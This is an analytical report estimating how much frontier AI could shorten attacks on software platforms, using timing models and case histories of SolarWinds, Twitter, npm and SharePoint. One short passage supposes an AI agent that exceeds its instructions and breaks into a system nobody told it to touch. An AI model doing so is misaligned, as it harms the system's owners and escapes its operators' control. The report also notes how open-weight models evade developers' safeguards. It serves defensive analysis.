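# Could frontier AI models let attackers compromise major software platforms in hours rather than days?

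## What it means to compromise a software platform in hours

A software platform is software or a service that many people and organizations depend on, such as an operating system, a browser, a service hosted for customers, or a channel that distributes code. An attacker compromises a platform by gaining control of it, or access to protected data, without the owner's permission. Until recently, people did nearly all the skilled work in such attacks. They searched code for flaws, wrote programs to exploit them, and typed commands to move through a victim's network. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can now do parts of this work. They often do it as AI agents, running tools and commands in a loop and choosing each step based on the results of the last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems can already help attackers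 with several steps of an attack.

The speed of an attack matters because defenders need time to respond. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in May 2025 that the time between a flaw being disclosed and being exploited had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Defenders cannot simply match that pace, because users tolerate few restarts and a hasty fix can do damage of its own. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives the example of the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which grounded airlines.

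### Three kinds of platform

Installed software, such as Windows or the Chrome browser, runs on its users' machines. An attacker who finds a flaw in such a program does not need to enter the vendor's network, because every copy of the same version has the same flaw. The attacker compromises machines one at a time, by taking control of a copy or reading data that the software should have protected. A laboratory demonstration compromises nobody, but it shows that every machine running that version is vulnerable. The vendor can fix the flaw with a patch, which protects a machine only after someone installs it.

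A hosted service, such as webmail or code hosting, runs on its operator's machines, and customers reach it over a network. To compromise the service, an attacker has to get into the operator's systems or reach customers' data through them. A thief who steals one customer's password has compromised only that account, unless it gives access to others. The operator can repair the service for all its customers at once, but an intruder inside it may also be able to reach all of them at once.

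Distribution channels are the app stores, update servers, and registries of ready-made components that deliver code to other people's machines. An attacker compromises a channel by sending code through it under a name that recipients trust. This allows a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or updates they already trust. The reach of such an attack is easy to overstate. If a malicious component stays online for an hour and nobody installs it, the attacker has compromised the channel but no one downstream.

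The boundaries between types of platform are loose. ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behavior from the American nonprofit MITRE, lists Windows, macOS and Linux as platforms alongside hosted software and hosted infrastructure, but has no separate entry for distribution channels. A hosted service can also become a distribution channel after a breach. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned firm's investigations of breaches in 2025, describes intruders who stole keys and access tokens from a software vendor and used them to enter its customers' systems.

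### The stages of an intrusion

There are several standard ways to divide an attack into stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage chain from the defense company Lockheed Martin, which begins with reconnaissance and ends with the attacker acting to achieve their goal. MITRE's catalogue has fourteen headings, but five stages are enough for questions of timing.

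An attack that relies on a software flaw, or vulnerability, starts with finding one. The vulnerability is a zero-day if no patch exists when the attacker uses it, and an n-day if it is already public or patched but still open on machines without the update. Rodriguez and colleagues note that discovering a zero-day can take months of expert research. Using an n-day takes much less work because the attacker starts from someone else's discovery.

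The next step is to develop an exploit, the code or sequence of inputs that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. A model can be much better at this than at finding vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills separately. It found a clear advance in exploit development with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. Participating companies also reported many more vulnerabilities, but they had sharply increased spending on the search, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise was due to the model's skill.

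First access is the moment the attacker gets into one of the target's machines or accounts. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, exploits accounted for 32% of initial infections and deceptive phone calls for 11%, while in another 10% the intruder built on an earlier compromise. An attacker who talks a help desk into resetting a password doesn't need a vulnerability or an exploit, so a model that writes exploits quickly wouldn't make that attack faster.

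An intruder usually has to move from the first machine to others, because the data or controls worth having are elsewhere. This step, called lateral movement, often involves collecting more passwords and permissions, and the attacker may return to reconnaissance several times. Some attackers need little lateral movement. Mandiant describes spies who ran nearly an entire operation from routers and similar network devices, reading passwords from the passing traffic.

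In the last stage, the attacker carries out the goal, which may be to copy data, destroy or lock systems, or publish altered code. This stage affects the speed of an attack differently from the earlier ones because the attacker may choose to delay it, sometimes for months.

### What each clock measures

A claim that an attack "took six hours" is meaningless unless we know which events mark the start and end of that period. The table lists different ways to measure an attack's duration and applies them to one invented example. A vendor releases a patch at 9:00 on Monday. The attacker starts studying it at 9:00 on Tuesday, has a working exploit by 21:00 on Wednesday, and enters the target at 9:00 on Thursday. This is the first observed attack on that flaw. The attacker moves to a second machine at 9:30 and has copied the protected data by 15:00.

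| Clock | Starts | Stops | Invented attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development time | Attacker begins work on a known vulnerability | Exploit works | 36 hours |
| Time to exploit | Vendor releases the patch | First observed attack on the flaw | 3 days |
| Patch gap | Vendor releases the patch | Most machines have the patch | 30 days |
| Breakout time | First access | Lateral movement begins | 30 minutes |
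| Access-to-goal time | First access | Attacker reaches the goal | 6 hours |
| Total attack time | Attacker begins work | Attacker reaches the goal | 54 hours |
| Dwell time | First access | Defender detects the intruder | 14 days |

The same attack took half an hour, six hours, three days or two weeks, depending on which interval is measured. Suppose a model writes the exploit in 2 hours instead of 36, and every later step takes as long as before. The total attack time falls from 54 hours to 20, and time to exploit falls from 72 hours to 38. Breakout time and the six hours after first access do not change. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI had cut the attack from days to hours, even though a defender watching the network on the day of the break-in would see no difference.

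Measured times in real intrusions also vary widely, depending on the interval measured. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median hand-off in Mandiant's 2025 cases took 22 seconds, down from more than 8 hours in 2022. The hand-off is the interval between one criminal group's first access and the moment a second group can use it. Yet the median dwell time across the 2025 investigations was 14 days, and 122 days in espionage cases. These medians cover many different intrusions, so they do not describe any one attack. The change in hand-off time does show that an attack stage can become much faster without AI being the main cause. It shortened because the first group began installing the second group's tools during the initial infection, and Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

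Dwell time is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because a long one may mean a slow attacker, a fast attacker who stayed to gather information, or a defender who kept poor records. Breakout time better reflects the attacker's speed, although it ends well before the attacker reaches their goal. CrowdStrike (2026) defines it as the time between initial access and lateral movement to another system, and reports a 2025 average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions.

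Time to exploit is negative when the attack comes before the patch. Kutscher's estimated mean for 2025, for example, is minus seven days. A negative value does not measure how quickly the attacker worked, since they may have spent months preparing the zero-day. The recorded time also depends on when someone detects the attack. In an older analysis on Google Cloud's site, Mandiant called its figures conservative because victims often do not disclose the date of first exploitation, and some attacks go unnoticed for a while. The true interval is therefore often shorter than the recorded one.

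### How much a faster model shortens the whole attack

Take the total attack time and split it in two. Let Tw be the hours of work that a model can speed up, by a factor s, and let Tf be the hours of waiting that it cannot shorten. Without the model the attack takes Tw + Tf. With it, the attack takes Tw/s + Tf. The speed-up of the whole is the ratio of the two:

speed-up = (Tw + Tf) / (Tw/s + Tf)

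Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that a computer gains little when only part of a program runs faster.

If an attack takes 72 hours of work and 8 hours of waiting, a model that does the work 20 times as fast cuts the work to 3.6 hours and the total from 80 hours to 11.6. The whole attack is then about 6.9 times as fast. If the same attack involves 40 hours of waiting, the total falls from 112 hours to 43.6. That is a speed-up of about 2.6 times, and the attack still takes nearly two days.

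Whether an attack takes hours or days can depend more on the waiting than on the model. If "hours" means less than a day, the work in the first case has to fit into the 16 hours that the waiting leaves free. Any s above 4.5 achieves that, so a modest model is enough. In the second case, the total approaches Tf as s grows, so no model can bring the attack below 40 hours.

Lohn suggests several delays that could belong in Tf. An intruder cannot copy data out faster than the network connection allows. Attackers also go slowly on purpose, because a burst of unusual activity sets off alarms, and they may hold back a valuable technique so that defenders cannot study it. Decisions can also wait on people, since organizations leave many operational choices to experts and may not trust a machine with them. We can add the wait for the victim, since an altered update does nothing until somebody installs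 it. Lohn concludes that a campaign stays slow if any part of it stays slow. The formula supports the general point, but the conclusion is a little too strong, since the attack with 40 hours of waiting was still shortened by more than half.

The formula treats an attack as a single sequence of tasks, but in real attacks some waiting overlaps with work, and adding the two then overstates the total. The factor s also differs from stage to stage. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring an AI system's completion time on a task against a human baseline, which gives an estimate of s for that task alone, and they count the success rate separately. Failed attempts can cancel much of the time saved. If the model in the first example succeeds on only one attempt in four, repeats all the work each time, and makes its attempts one after another, the expected work rises from 3.6 hours to 14.4 and the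 total to 22.4. An attacker can recover some of this time by running many agents in parallel, or by attacking many targets and accepting whichever is compromised first, which Lohn regards as a kind of speed in its own right. These methods help much less against one particular platform with one narrow way in.

### Who directs the model, and how far the harm can spread

Lohn, like most writers on security, sorts attackers by type and motive into groups such as states, criminals and activists. For AI-driven intrusions, asking who controls the model is at least as useful, because that determines who can interrupt it.

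When a customer misuses a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every request. The developer can turn customers away, keep logs, and run a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. Each refusal delays the attacker. Lohn doubts that such controls work well against very large numbers of users and requests, and notes that a rejected customer may find a less scrupulous provider.

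An attacker running an open-weight model faces none of this, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them outside the developer's control, with no account to close and no log for the developer to read. The attacker has to supply the computing power, though, and slow hardware lowers s. The model may also be weaker than the best hosted ones, though how much this matters depends on the task. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding. Recognizing a vulnerability is only one stage of an intrusion.

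The remaining actor is a model that acts beyond its instructions. While pursuing a legitimate task, an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to touch. No human attacker has to choose the target or approve the next step, which removes one source of delay. But the agent usually runs on machines that belong to its developer or a customer, who can switch it off as soon as they notice, so the time they take to notice also matters.

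These durations don't measure how much harm a compromise can cause. Security engineers use the term blast radius for the harm that can follow if an attacker gets hold of one model, account or credential, or if it misbehaves. A key that signs updates for millions of machines has a far larger blast radius than a password that opens a single mailbox. Mandiant's report describes a case between these two. Many companies run large numbers of virtual servers on shared host machines, and an intruder who controls a host's storage can lock every server on it at once. If the same login system also controls the backups, one stolen identity may be enough to cut the company off from both its servers and its backups.

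A credential's blast radius affects how quickly an attack can proceed. If one credential opens every system, the attacker needs almost no lateral movement, which is otherwise one of the longer stages, so the attack is faster even without AI. A defender can restore that stage by limiting each credential to one system. A model may get through the added work quickly, but if the defender also requires a second person to approve every sensitive change, the attacker has to wait for that person or find a way around the rule.

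## SolarWinds, Twitter and npm: how long past compromises took

Between 2019 and 2025, attackers compromised SolarWinds' Orion, an installed product; Twitter, a hosted service; and npm, a registry that distributes software components. There are fairly good records of how long these attacks took. They show how fast people could already work, which is the baseline for any claim that AI speeds up attacks.

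### SolarWinds, 2019–2020

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organizations manage their internal networks. Many Fortune 500 companies and a large part of the federal government used Orion, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021). Intruders entered the company's network and tampered with its build system, which turns source code into a finished product. SolarWinds then delivered the intruders' backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, to its customers in a normal update.

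SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, gives a provisional timeline that starts with suspicious activity in September 2019. KrebsOnSecurity dates first access to September 4, and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive dates the attackers' first known test to September 12. By SolarWinds' account, an Orion update carried test code to customers in October, though ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019* dates the trial runs to December. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that the tests went on through November. The attackers began inserting the real backdoor on February 20, 2020, 169 days after first access, and removed it in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12, 465 days after first access.

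The attackers went from first access to a first test in only eight days. Most of the 169 days went to further testing and to a gap of about twelve weeks between the last known tests and the real backdoor. They spent part of that gap preparing. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attackers acquired most of the campaign's infrastructure between December 2019 and March 2020.

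The testing probably involved a lot of deliberate waiting. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the intruders wanted to know whether they could alter Orion without setting off alarms or alerting its developers. An attacker finds this out by leaving altered code in place and seeing whether anyone reacts, and writing the code faster doesn't shorten the wait. The attackers also depended on SolarWinds' release schedule, because their code reached customers only when the company shipped an update. Unit 42 dates the first harmful updates to about March 2020, which suggests the attackers waited at least a week after February 20.

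Even then, the attackers had only a way into customers' networks and still had to get past each customer's firewalls and other controls. The company's timeline has no dates for those later intrusions. The 169 days therefore measure the time to a working backdoor in the product, which is shorter than the time to stolen data. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that may have been related to the attack, one of them in November 2020, but neither investigation had found the backdoor.

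### Twitter, July 2020

The attack on Twitter took either about a day or more than ten weeks, depending on when it started. New York's financial regulator investigated it, and SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* summarizes the findings. On the afternoon of July 14, 2020, callers posing as Twitter's IT department persuaded at least one employee to give up login details. That employee had no access to the internal tools for managing accounts, but the attackers used the login to explore the network and identify colleagues who had it. They targeted those colleagues on July 15 and, just before 2:00 p.m., took over several accounts with short, sought-after names. The regulator put the time from the phishing calls to the takeovers at roughly 24 hours. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) describes the same two steps without giving clock times.

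The attackers then quickly took over prominent accounts. *The Twitter account hacks*, a timeline from the cryptocurrency news site The Block, puts the first of these takeovers at 2:16 p.m. Eastern time and lists at least 30 over the next four hours. The attackers used the accounts of Barack Obama, Bill Gates and others to advertise a bitcoin scam, which brought in about $118,000, according to the regulator. Twitter later said the attackers had targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 of them and opened the private messages of 36.

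Detection took hours at most, because anyone on Twitter could see the false messages. Some employees had already reported the phishing calls to Twitter's fraud monitoring team. To contain the attack, Twitter withdrew employees' access to internal systems and temporarily stopped many customers from posting or changing their passwords.

The regulator's 24-hour figure may leave out most of the preparation. One of the attackers, a 17-year-old from Florida, later pleaded guilty. His state court docket, *Case Number 20-CF-008794-A* (2020), lists May 3, 2020 as the date of the unauthorized access, 73 days before the takeovers. MSSP Alert's *Twitter Hack 2020 Investigation FAQ*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the scheme started around then with phone calls to Twitter employees.

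*Revisiting the Twitter Hack* (2021), from the newsletter Saving Journalism, reconstructs some of the later dates from court papers. On July 7 the attackers joined a forum for trading usernames, and by July 14 they were offering to take over accounts for buyers. It is still unclear what they did inside Twitter in May and June. They may have spent those weeks studying its systems, or they may have had access but no plan for using it. A model could have sped up their work in those weeks only if they were studying the systems.

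### npm, September 2025

Programmers who write in JavaScript, the main language of web pages, usually download ready-made components, called packages, from the npm registry. On September 8, 2025, an attacker tricked a maintainer, Josh Junon, into giving up control of his npm account and used it to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had about 2.6 billion downloads a week. *We Got Lucky* (Eriksen, 2025) is an account of the attack from Aikido, the security company that warned Junon.

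There is little evidence about the attackers' preparation. *The Great npm Heist*, an article on the security news site Breached.Company, says that they registered a web address for their phishing email on Friday, September 5, and sent the email at 13:00 UTC the following Monday. Harel (2025), in *npm Supply Chain Attack*, puts the first malicious release at 13:16. If both times are right, 16 minutes passed between the email and the release, including the time Junon took to read and answer the email. Nobody has established how long the attackers spent writing the malicious code.

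Accounts differ on how quickly the malicious releases were detected. United Nations University says Aikido's systems detected them within minutes and Junon received a warning within five minutes. But according to the warning itself, quoted in fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, the releases had begun an hour earlier. Perhaps software flagged the packages within minutes and a person reached Junon about an hour later. Harel dates the public alerts to about 15:20 and reports that maintainers restored clean versions within two hours. Junon could do little himself because the attackers locked him out of his account for nearly 12 hours.

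Eriksen cites the software company JFrog, which estimated that the malicious versions were downloaded 2.6 million times in that short time, about as many downloads as these packages normally receive in ten minutes. The security company Wiz found the malicious code in 10% of cloud environments. But the code tried only to steal cryptocurrency, and Decipher's *Targeted Attack Compromises Popular npm Packages* (2025) reports that the wallets linked to the attack held about $600. Eriksen attributes the limited damage to luck, since the same code could have stolen passwords or locked files on company servers.

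A few days later, another attacker released a self-copying program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud on npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole their credentials and used them to infect other packages they maintained. According to ReversingLabs' *FAQ Shai-hulud Explained*, the first known infected package appeared at 17:58 UTC on September 14, and the company's researchers detected the worm on September 15, between 6 and 30 hours later. By September 16, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, including, briefly, some from CrowdStrike.

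The worm needed no one to direct each infection, so most of its spreading time went to waiting for developers to install something. How long it took to prepare is unknown. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* raises the possibility that an earlier attack on Nx, a tool that programmers get through npm, was a prelude. The Nx attackers stole developers' credentials, and Eriksen dates that attack to August 26. If the two are connected, the preparation took at least 19 days.

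### What a faster attacker would have gained

None of these accounts separates hours of work from hours of waiting, so the speed-up formula can only give a range. The table assumes a model that works 20 times as fast as the attackers did. One column treats the whole interval as work, the best case for the model, and the other assumes that half of it was waiting that no model could shorten.

| Attack | Interval | Recorded time | With the model, if all was work | With the model, if half was waiting |
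|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | First access to real backdoor | 169 days | 8.5 days | 89 days |
| Twitter | Phishing calls on July 14 to first takeovers | 24 hours | 1.2 hours | 12.6 hours |
| npm, including known preparation | Web address registered to first malicious release | 3 days | 3.6 hours | 38 hours |
| npm, attack only | Phishing email to first malicious release | 16 minutes | 48 seconds | 8.4 minutes |

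For SolarWinds, it is more realistic to assume that half the time was spent waiting, since 82 of the 169 days came after the last known tests. The model would have saved the attackers between 80 and 160 days, far more than in any other case, but the attack would still have taken more than a week. To finish within a day, the attackers would have needed a model 169 times as fast as they were, without waiting for releases or spending time checking for alarms.

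The Twitter attackers apparently used no software exploit. A model that could explore the network and prepare the calls might still have saved them several hours, but part of the interval was overnight, and they had to reach the right employees at work. In the attack on Junon's account, the three days between registering the web address and sending the email included a weekend. If the attackers had finished preparing on Friday and were waiting for a working day, a faster model would have saved them almost no time.

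The formula predicts an even smaller speedup for the spread of Shai-Hulud. An ordinary program was already spreading the worm at machine speed, so the remaining delay came from waiting for developers to install an infected package. A model could have helped write the worm faster, but nobody knows how long the writing took.

### Preparation, skill and the number of targets

Attackers could therefore compromise a major platform within hours without a frontier model. At npm, it took them minutes after the email went out. If AI changes anything important here, it must be how long preparation takes, how much skill it requires, or how many targets an attacker can handle.

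SolarWinds shows most clearly how long preparation can take. The attackers built a tool specifically for the company's development process and spent months making sure it worked unnoticed. With a model, they could build such a tool faster and shorten some of the testing. Failed attempts would then take less time, so an attacker could try the same thing at several companies.

The attacks required very different levels of skill. New York's regulator described the Twitter attackers as "unsophisticated cyber crooks", while SolarWinds called the attack on its software one of the most complex and sophisticated in history. The purpose-built tool and months of testing support SolarWinds' description, although the company had an obvious reason to portray the intruders as exceptional after shipping a backdoor to its customers. SolarWinds also said that the U.S. government and many experts believed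 a foreign state was responsible, but its own investigation had not confirmed this. If a model enabled a group like the Twitter attackers to carry out a SolarWinds-style operation, the danger would increase even if the operation still took five months.

A shortage of people may also have limited what the Twitter attackers could do. Saving Journalism doubts that two teenagers could have handled the phone calls, the negotiations with buyers, the theft of private messages and the scam posts at the same time, and suspects a larger group. AI agents running in parallel could ease such a shortage. Shai-Hulud shows that conventional software can already reach many targets when the same steps work on every one, and Unit 42 has recorded further npm campaigns since, including one in April 2026 that used the worm's name. A model would help attackers more where targets differ, because an agent, unlike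 a fixed program, can adjust its steps to each network.

### What the industry figures for 2025 measure

These attacks are famous because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how fast a typical intrusion is. The best-known averages come from CrowdStrike and Mandiant, whose staff see many real attacks, but mostly at organizations that hire them. Both companies also sell defense against intruders, so they benefit from reporting alarming numbers.

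CrowdStrike reports that the average breakout took 29 minutes in 2025 and calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of first access. Breakout speed matters a great deal to a security team that has to isolate a machine before the intruder moves to another. But if a model cut the average breakout time to zero, the attacker would save only 29 minutes. At Twitter, the attackers took up to a day to complete a roughly comparable step, getting from the first employee's login to a colleague with the right tools, and they still took over the accounts they wanted.

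CrowdStrike credits AI with part of the acceleration and reports an 89% rise in activity by attackers who use it. But its announcement doesn't compare breakout times with and without AI, so it's unclear how much of the change AI caused. It also describes intruders moving through trusted accounts, which could speed up a breakout with or without AI. Mandiant is more cautious about AI's role in 2025. Kutscher mentions malware that used AI tools already installed on victims' machines to search for configuration files, but attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

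Mandiant's median hand-off time of 22 seconds reflects how well two criminal groups coordinate, not how fast either works afterward. It is most relevant to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment. Attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of ransomware operations in 2025, twice the share in 2024.

While CrowdStrike's breakout time fell, median dwell time, which also counts the time an intruder stays hidden after spreading, rose from 11 days to 14. Kutscher thinks it probably rose because intruders got better at evading detection. Organizations did improve at detecting intrusions themselves, finding the first evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

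The longer an intrusion lasts, the harder it is to tell when it began. Kutscher describes spies who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organizations delete their activity logs after 90 days. By the time such an organization discovers the intruder, it may have no record of how or when the attack began. SolarWinds dates the earliest suspicious activity its investigators found to September 2019, but the attackers may have entered before then and taken longer than 169 days.

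## SharePoint, July 2025: how soon a patched flaw is attacked

Unlike the Twitter and npm attackers, who tricked people, the attackers who targeted Microsoft's SharePoint in July 2025 exploited software flaws, so this case can show how quickly attackers make use of a vulnerability. Organizations use SharePoint to store and share documents, and many run it on their own servers. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), the flaws affected only those servers and not SharePoint Online, the version Microsoft hosts. Researchers call the attack ToolShell.

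### From the first demonstration to the emergency patch

A contestant first demonstrated the attack at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest that Techzine dates to May 15–17, 2025, but the public learned almost nothing about how it worked. Microsoft released a patch on July 8, according to CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency. Microsoft's analysis suggests that attackers tried to use the flaws to enter organizations as early as July 7, the day before the patch. Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors* (2025) adds that the security company Check Point saw attempts that day against a major Western government. It is unclear how these attackers had learned of the flaws.

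Everyone else could study the patch to work out the attack. About a week after the patch's release, researchers at the German company Code White showed they could reproduce the attack but did not publish their code. Another researcher published a missing detail on July 17. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) records the first wave of mass attacks at 12:51 UTC that day, probably a test, and a "widely successful" wave at 18:06 UTC on July 18. CrowdStrike (2025) noticed a burst of attempts about eleven hours before the successful wave. Eye Security saw another burst at 07:28 UTC on July 19.

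Attackers could also bypass Microsoft's July 8 patch using two related flaws. Microsoft published emergency guidance on July 19 and then released new patches, on July 19 according to Eye Security and on July 20 and 21 according to Kutscher.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| End of the contest to the first patch | 52 days |
| First known attempt to the first patch | 1 day |
| First patch to Code White's reproduction | About 7 days |
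| First patch to the first wave of mass attacks | 9 days |
| First wave to the widely successful wave | 29 hours |
| Widely successful wave to the next one | 13 hours |
| Widely successful wave to the emergency patches | 1 to 3 days |
| First known attempt to the first ransomware | 11 days |

Only the waves of attack came within hours of one another. Rapid7's *ToolShell Exploitation Threat Report* (2025) lists further attempts from new attacker infrastructure on July 14, during the nine days before the waves. But attacks did not rise sharply until July 17, after the missing detail became public or at about the same time.

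Eye Security scanned more than 23,000 SharePoint servers and found that attackers had compromised over 400 of them, or less than 2%. The intruders copied secret keys that could let them return even after the owner installed the patch, so the owner had to replace the keys as well. At the customer where Eye Security first noticed the attack, security software blocked the intruders before they moved to other systems.

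Microsoft named three groups among the attackers. It links Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon to the Chinese state, and believes with moderate confidence that the third, Storm-2603, is based in China. Storm-2603 began deploying ransomware on July 18. Kutscher counts at least two groups that attacked before the emergency patches and three more that joined afterwards, when server owners could already have installed a patch. Most of the intruders explored the network and secured their access, and a minority went on to encrypt files.

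### One attack, several times to exploit

Security companies first described the mass attacks as zero-day attacks, and Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) marked both newer flaws as zero-days. SecurityWeek's *ToolShell Zero-Day Attacks on SharePoint* (2025) reported confusion over which flaws the attackers were using. On July 29 Eye Security corrected its account. It now believed that the attackers had used the original flaws, which Microsoft had patched on July 8, and that a server with that patch would have withstood the waves of attacks it had observed. Kutscher still counts one of the newer flaws as a zero-day that at least two groups exploited.

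The time to exploit depends on which account is right. Measured from the same patch, it is −1 day if the July 7 attempt counts and +9 days if only the mass attacks do. If the newer flaws count separately and the attackers used them from July 17 or 18, it is between −1 and −4 days. Eye Security's correction seems more credible, because the company withdrew its own claim to have caught a zero-day and Microsoft also named the original flaws in its description of the attacks. If the correction is right, most victims could have protected themselves by installing the patch within nine days.

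Nobody has shown that AI played any part in these attacks, but it could shorten an interval like these nine days. If attackers needed all nine to work out an exploit from the patch, a model 20 times as fast would have finished in about 11 hours, and the mass attacks could have started on July 9. If they spent half the time waiting, for instance for the missing detail to become public, the attacks would have started after 4.7 days. In either case, many more servers would have lacked the patch when the attacks began. Before July 8, outsiders had no patch to study, so a model would have had to find the flaws without one.

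### What a time to exploit of minus seven days means

Google and Mandiant have measured the mean time to exploit since 2018. Information Security Buzz reports that it was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, then fell to 44 days, then 32, and then 5 in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

The mean does not show that attackers now usually arrive a week before the patch, because one very early attack can shift it by many days. In a hypothetical set of five flaws, two are first attacked 60 and 10 days before the patch, and the other three 1, 2 and 20 days after it. The mean is 9.4 days before the patch, but the median is one day after it. Without the earliest attack, the mean would be 3.25 days after the patch.

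The mean is also a poor measure of how fast attackers write exploits. If attackers halved the time they needed for the three patched flaws in the example, the mean would fall by only 2.3 days, to −11.7. It would fall further, to −15.4, if investigators discovered that the oldest attack had begun 90 days before the patch instead of 60, even though nobody had attacked any faster. The mean also depends on how quickly the vendor releases a patch. If Microsoft had released its first SharePoint patch on June 8, the same attempt on July 7 would have counted as +29 days instead of −1.

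A change in the mix of flaws has a similar effect. Zero-days made up 62% of exploited flaws in 2021 and 2022, according to Information Security Buzz, and 70% in 2023. Zero-days contribute negative values to the mean and n-days positive ones, so a larger share of zero-days lowers the mean even if attackers exploit neither kind any faster.

All these figures exclude the great majority of flaws, which nobody attacks. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that attackers exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. A company that installs a typical patch a month late will probably not be attacked through that flaw, but it can't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

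AI cannot explain most of the fall. The mean dropped by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. For most of that period, general-purpose models could not write useful exploits. TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says* gives two of Mandiant's explanations, neither of which involves AI. Organizations had become better at detecting zero-day attacks, so more attacks were counted, and they had started installing patches faster, which forced attackers to act sooner.

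Other organizations measure this time differently. Rapid7 (2026) counts from the publication of a flaw to its appearance on CISA's list of flaws known to be under attack, and found that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* (2026) reports that the mean by this measure fell from 61 days to 28.5, while Google's mean for the same year is minus one day. The magazine also cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that puts the median time to exploit at 771 days in 2018 and a matter of hours in 2024. Google's figure for 2018 is 63 days, too far from 771 for the two to be measuring the same thing. The time falls in all three series, but none of their absolute values can be taken as the general speed of attackers.

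### Attacks that began within hours

Individual cases are easier to interpret because they have a definite start and end. Amazon's security team reported that attackers tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites run on, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. In March 2026, attackers attacked a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after the advisory about it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that nobody had published an exploit, so they must have worked from the advisory's description. The cloud security company Sysdig recorded the first attack on a flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code, 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure.

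These times are much shorter than SharePoint's nine days, partly because the Langflow flaw was easier to exploit. It took a single request and no password, whereas the SharePoint attack combined two flaws and outsiders lacked a detail. Sysdig's Langflow evidence also came from honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. A hit on a honeypot shows that an attacker has started trying. A real organization may hold out longer or may have already installed the patch, although Sysdig says organizations take about 20 days to deploy a typical patch.

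Fast cases also get more attention than slow ones. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports on a larger sample. Among exploited flaws with a published proof of concept (code that demonstrates the flaw), attackers hit 91% within 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 35 minutes. But CrowdStrike selected flaws that attackers did exploit and for which they had code to copy, and we would expect the shortest times under those conditions.

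None of these times proves that AI did the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (2026) describes an intruder who went from a vulnerable Marimo server to a second machine in eight seconds, apparently without AI. The server was a decoy, and Sysdig had put a trap in it that had caught every AI-driven attacker it had studied on this flaw. This intruder looked at the trap twice without falling for it. The intruder had spent about four hours writing and debugging scripts, then started them with one command. A model could have saved most of those four hours, but breakout time includes only the eight seconds.

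### How much of the rise in 2026 is due to AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) claimed that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. The evidence is strong for discovery, where monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but weaker for exploitation.

Zero-day attacks have risen modestly, apart from one extraordinary month, but they should have multiplied if attackers were using AI to find flaws of their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month from January to August, up from 8 a month in 2025. August alone had 22. The average implies about 88 over the eight months, which leaves 66 for the other seven, or roughly nine a month. At nine a month,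 a full year would have 108, slightly more than the record of 100 that Google Cloud reports for 2023. It will take more data to tell whether August was the start of a trend.

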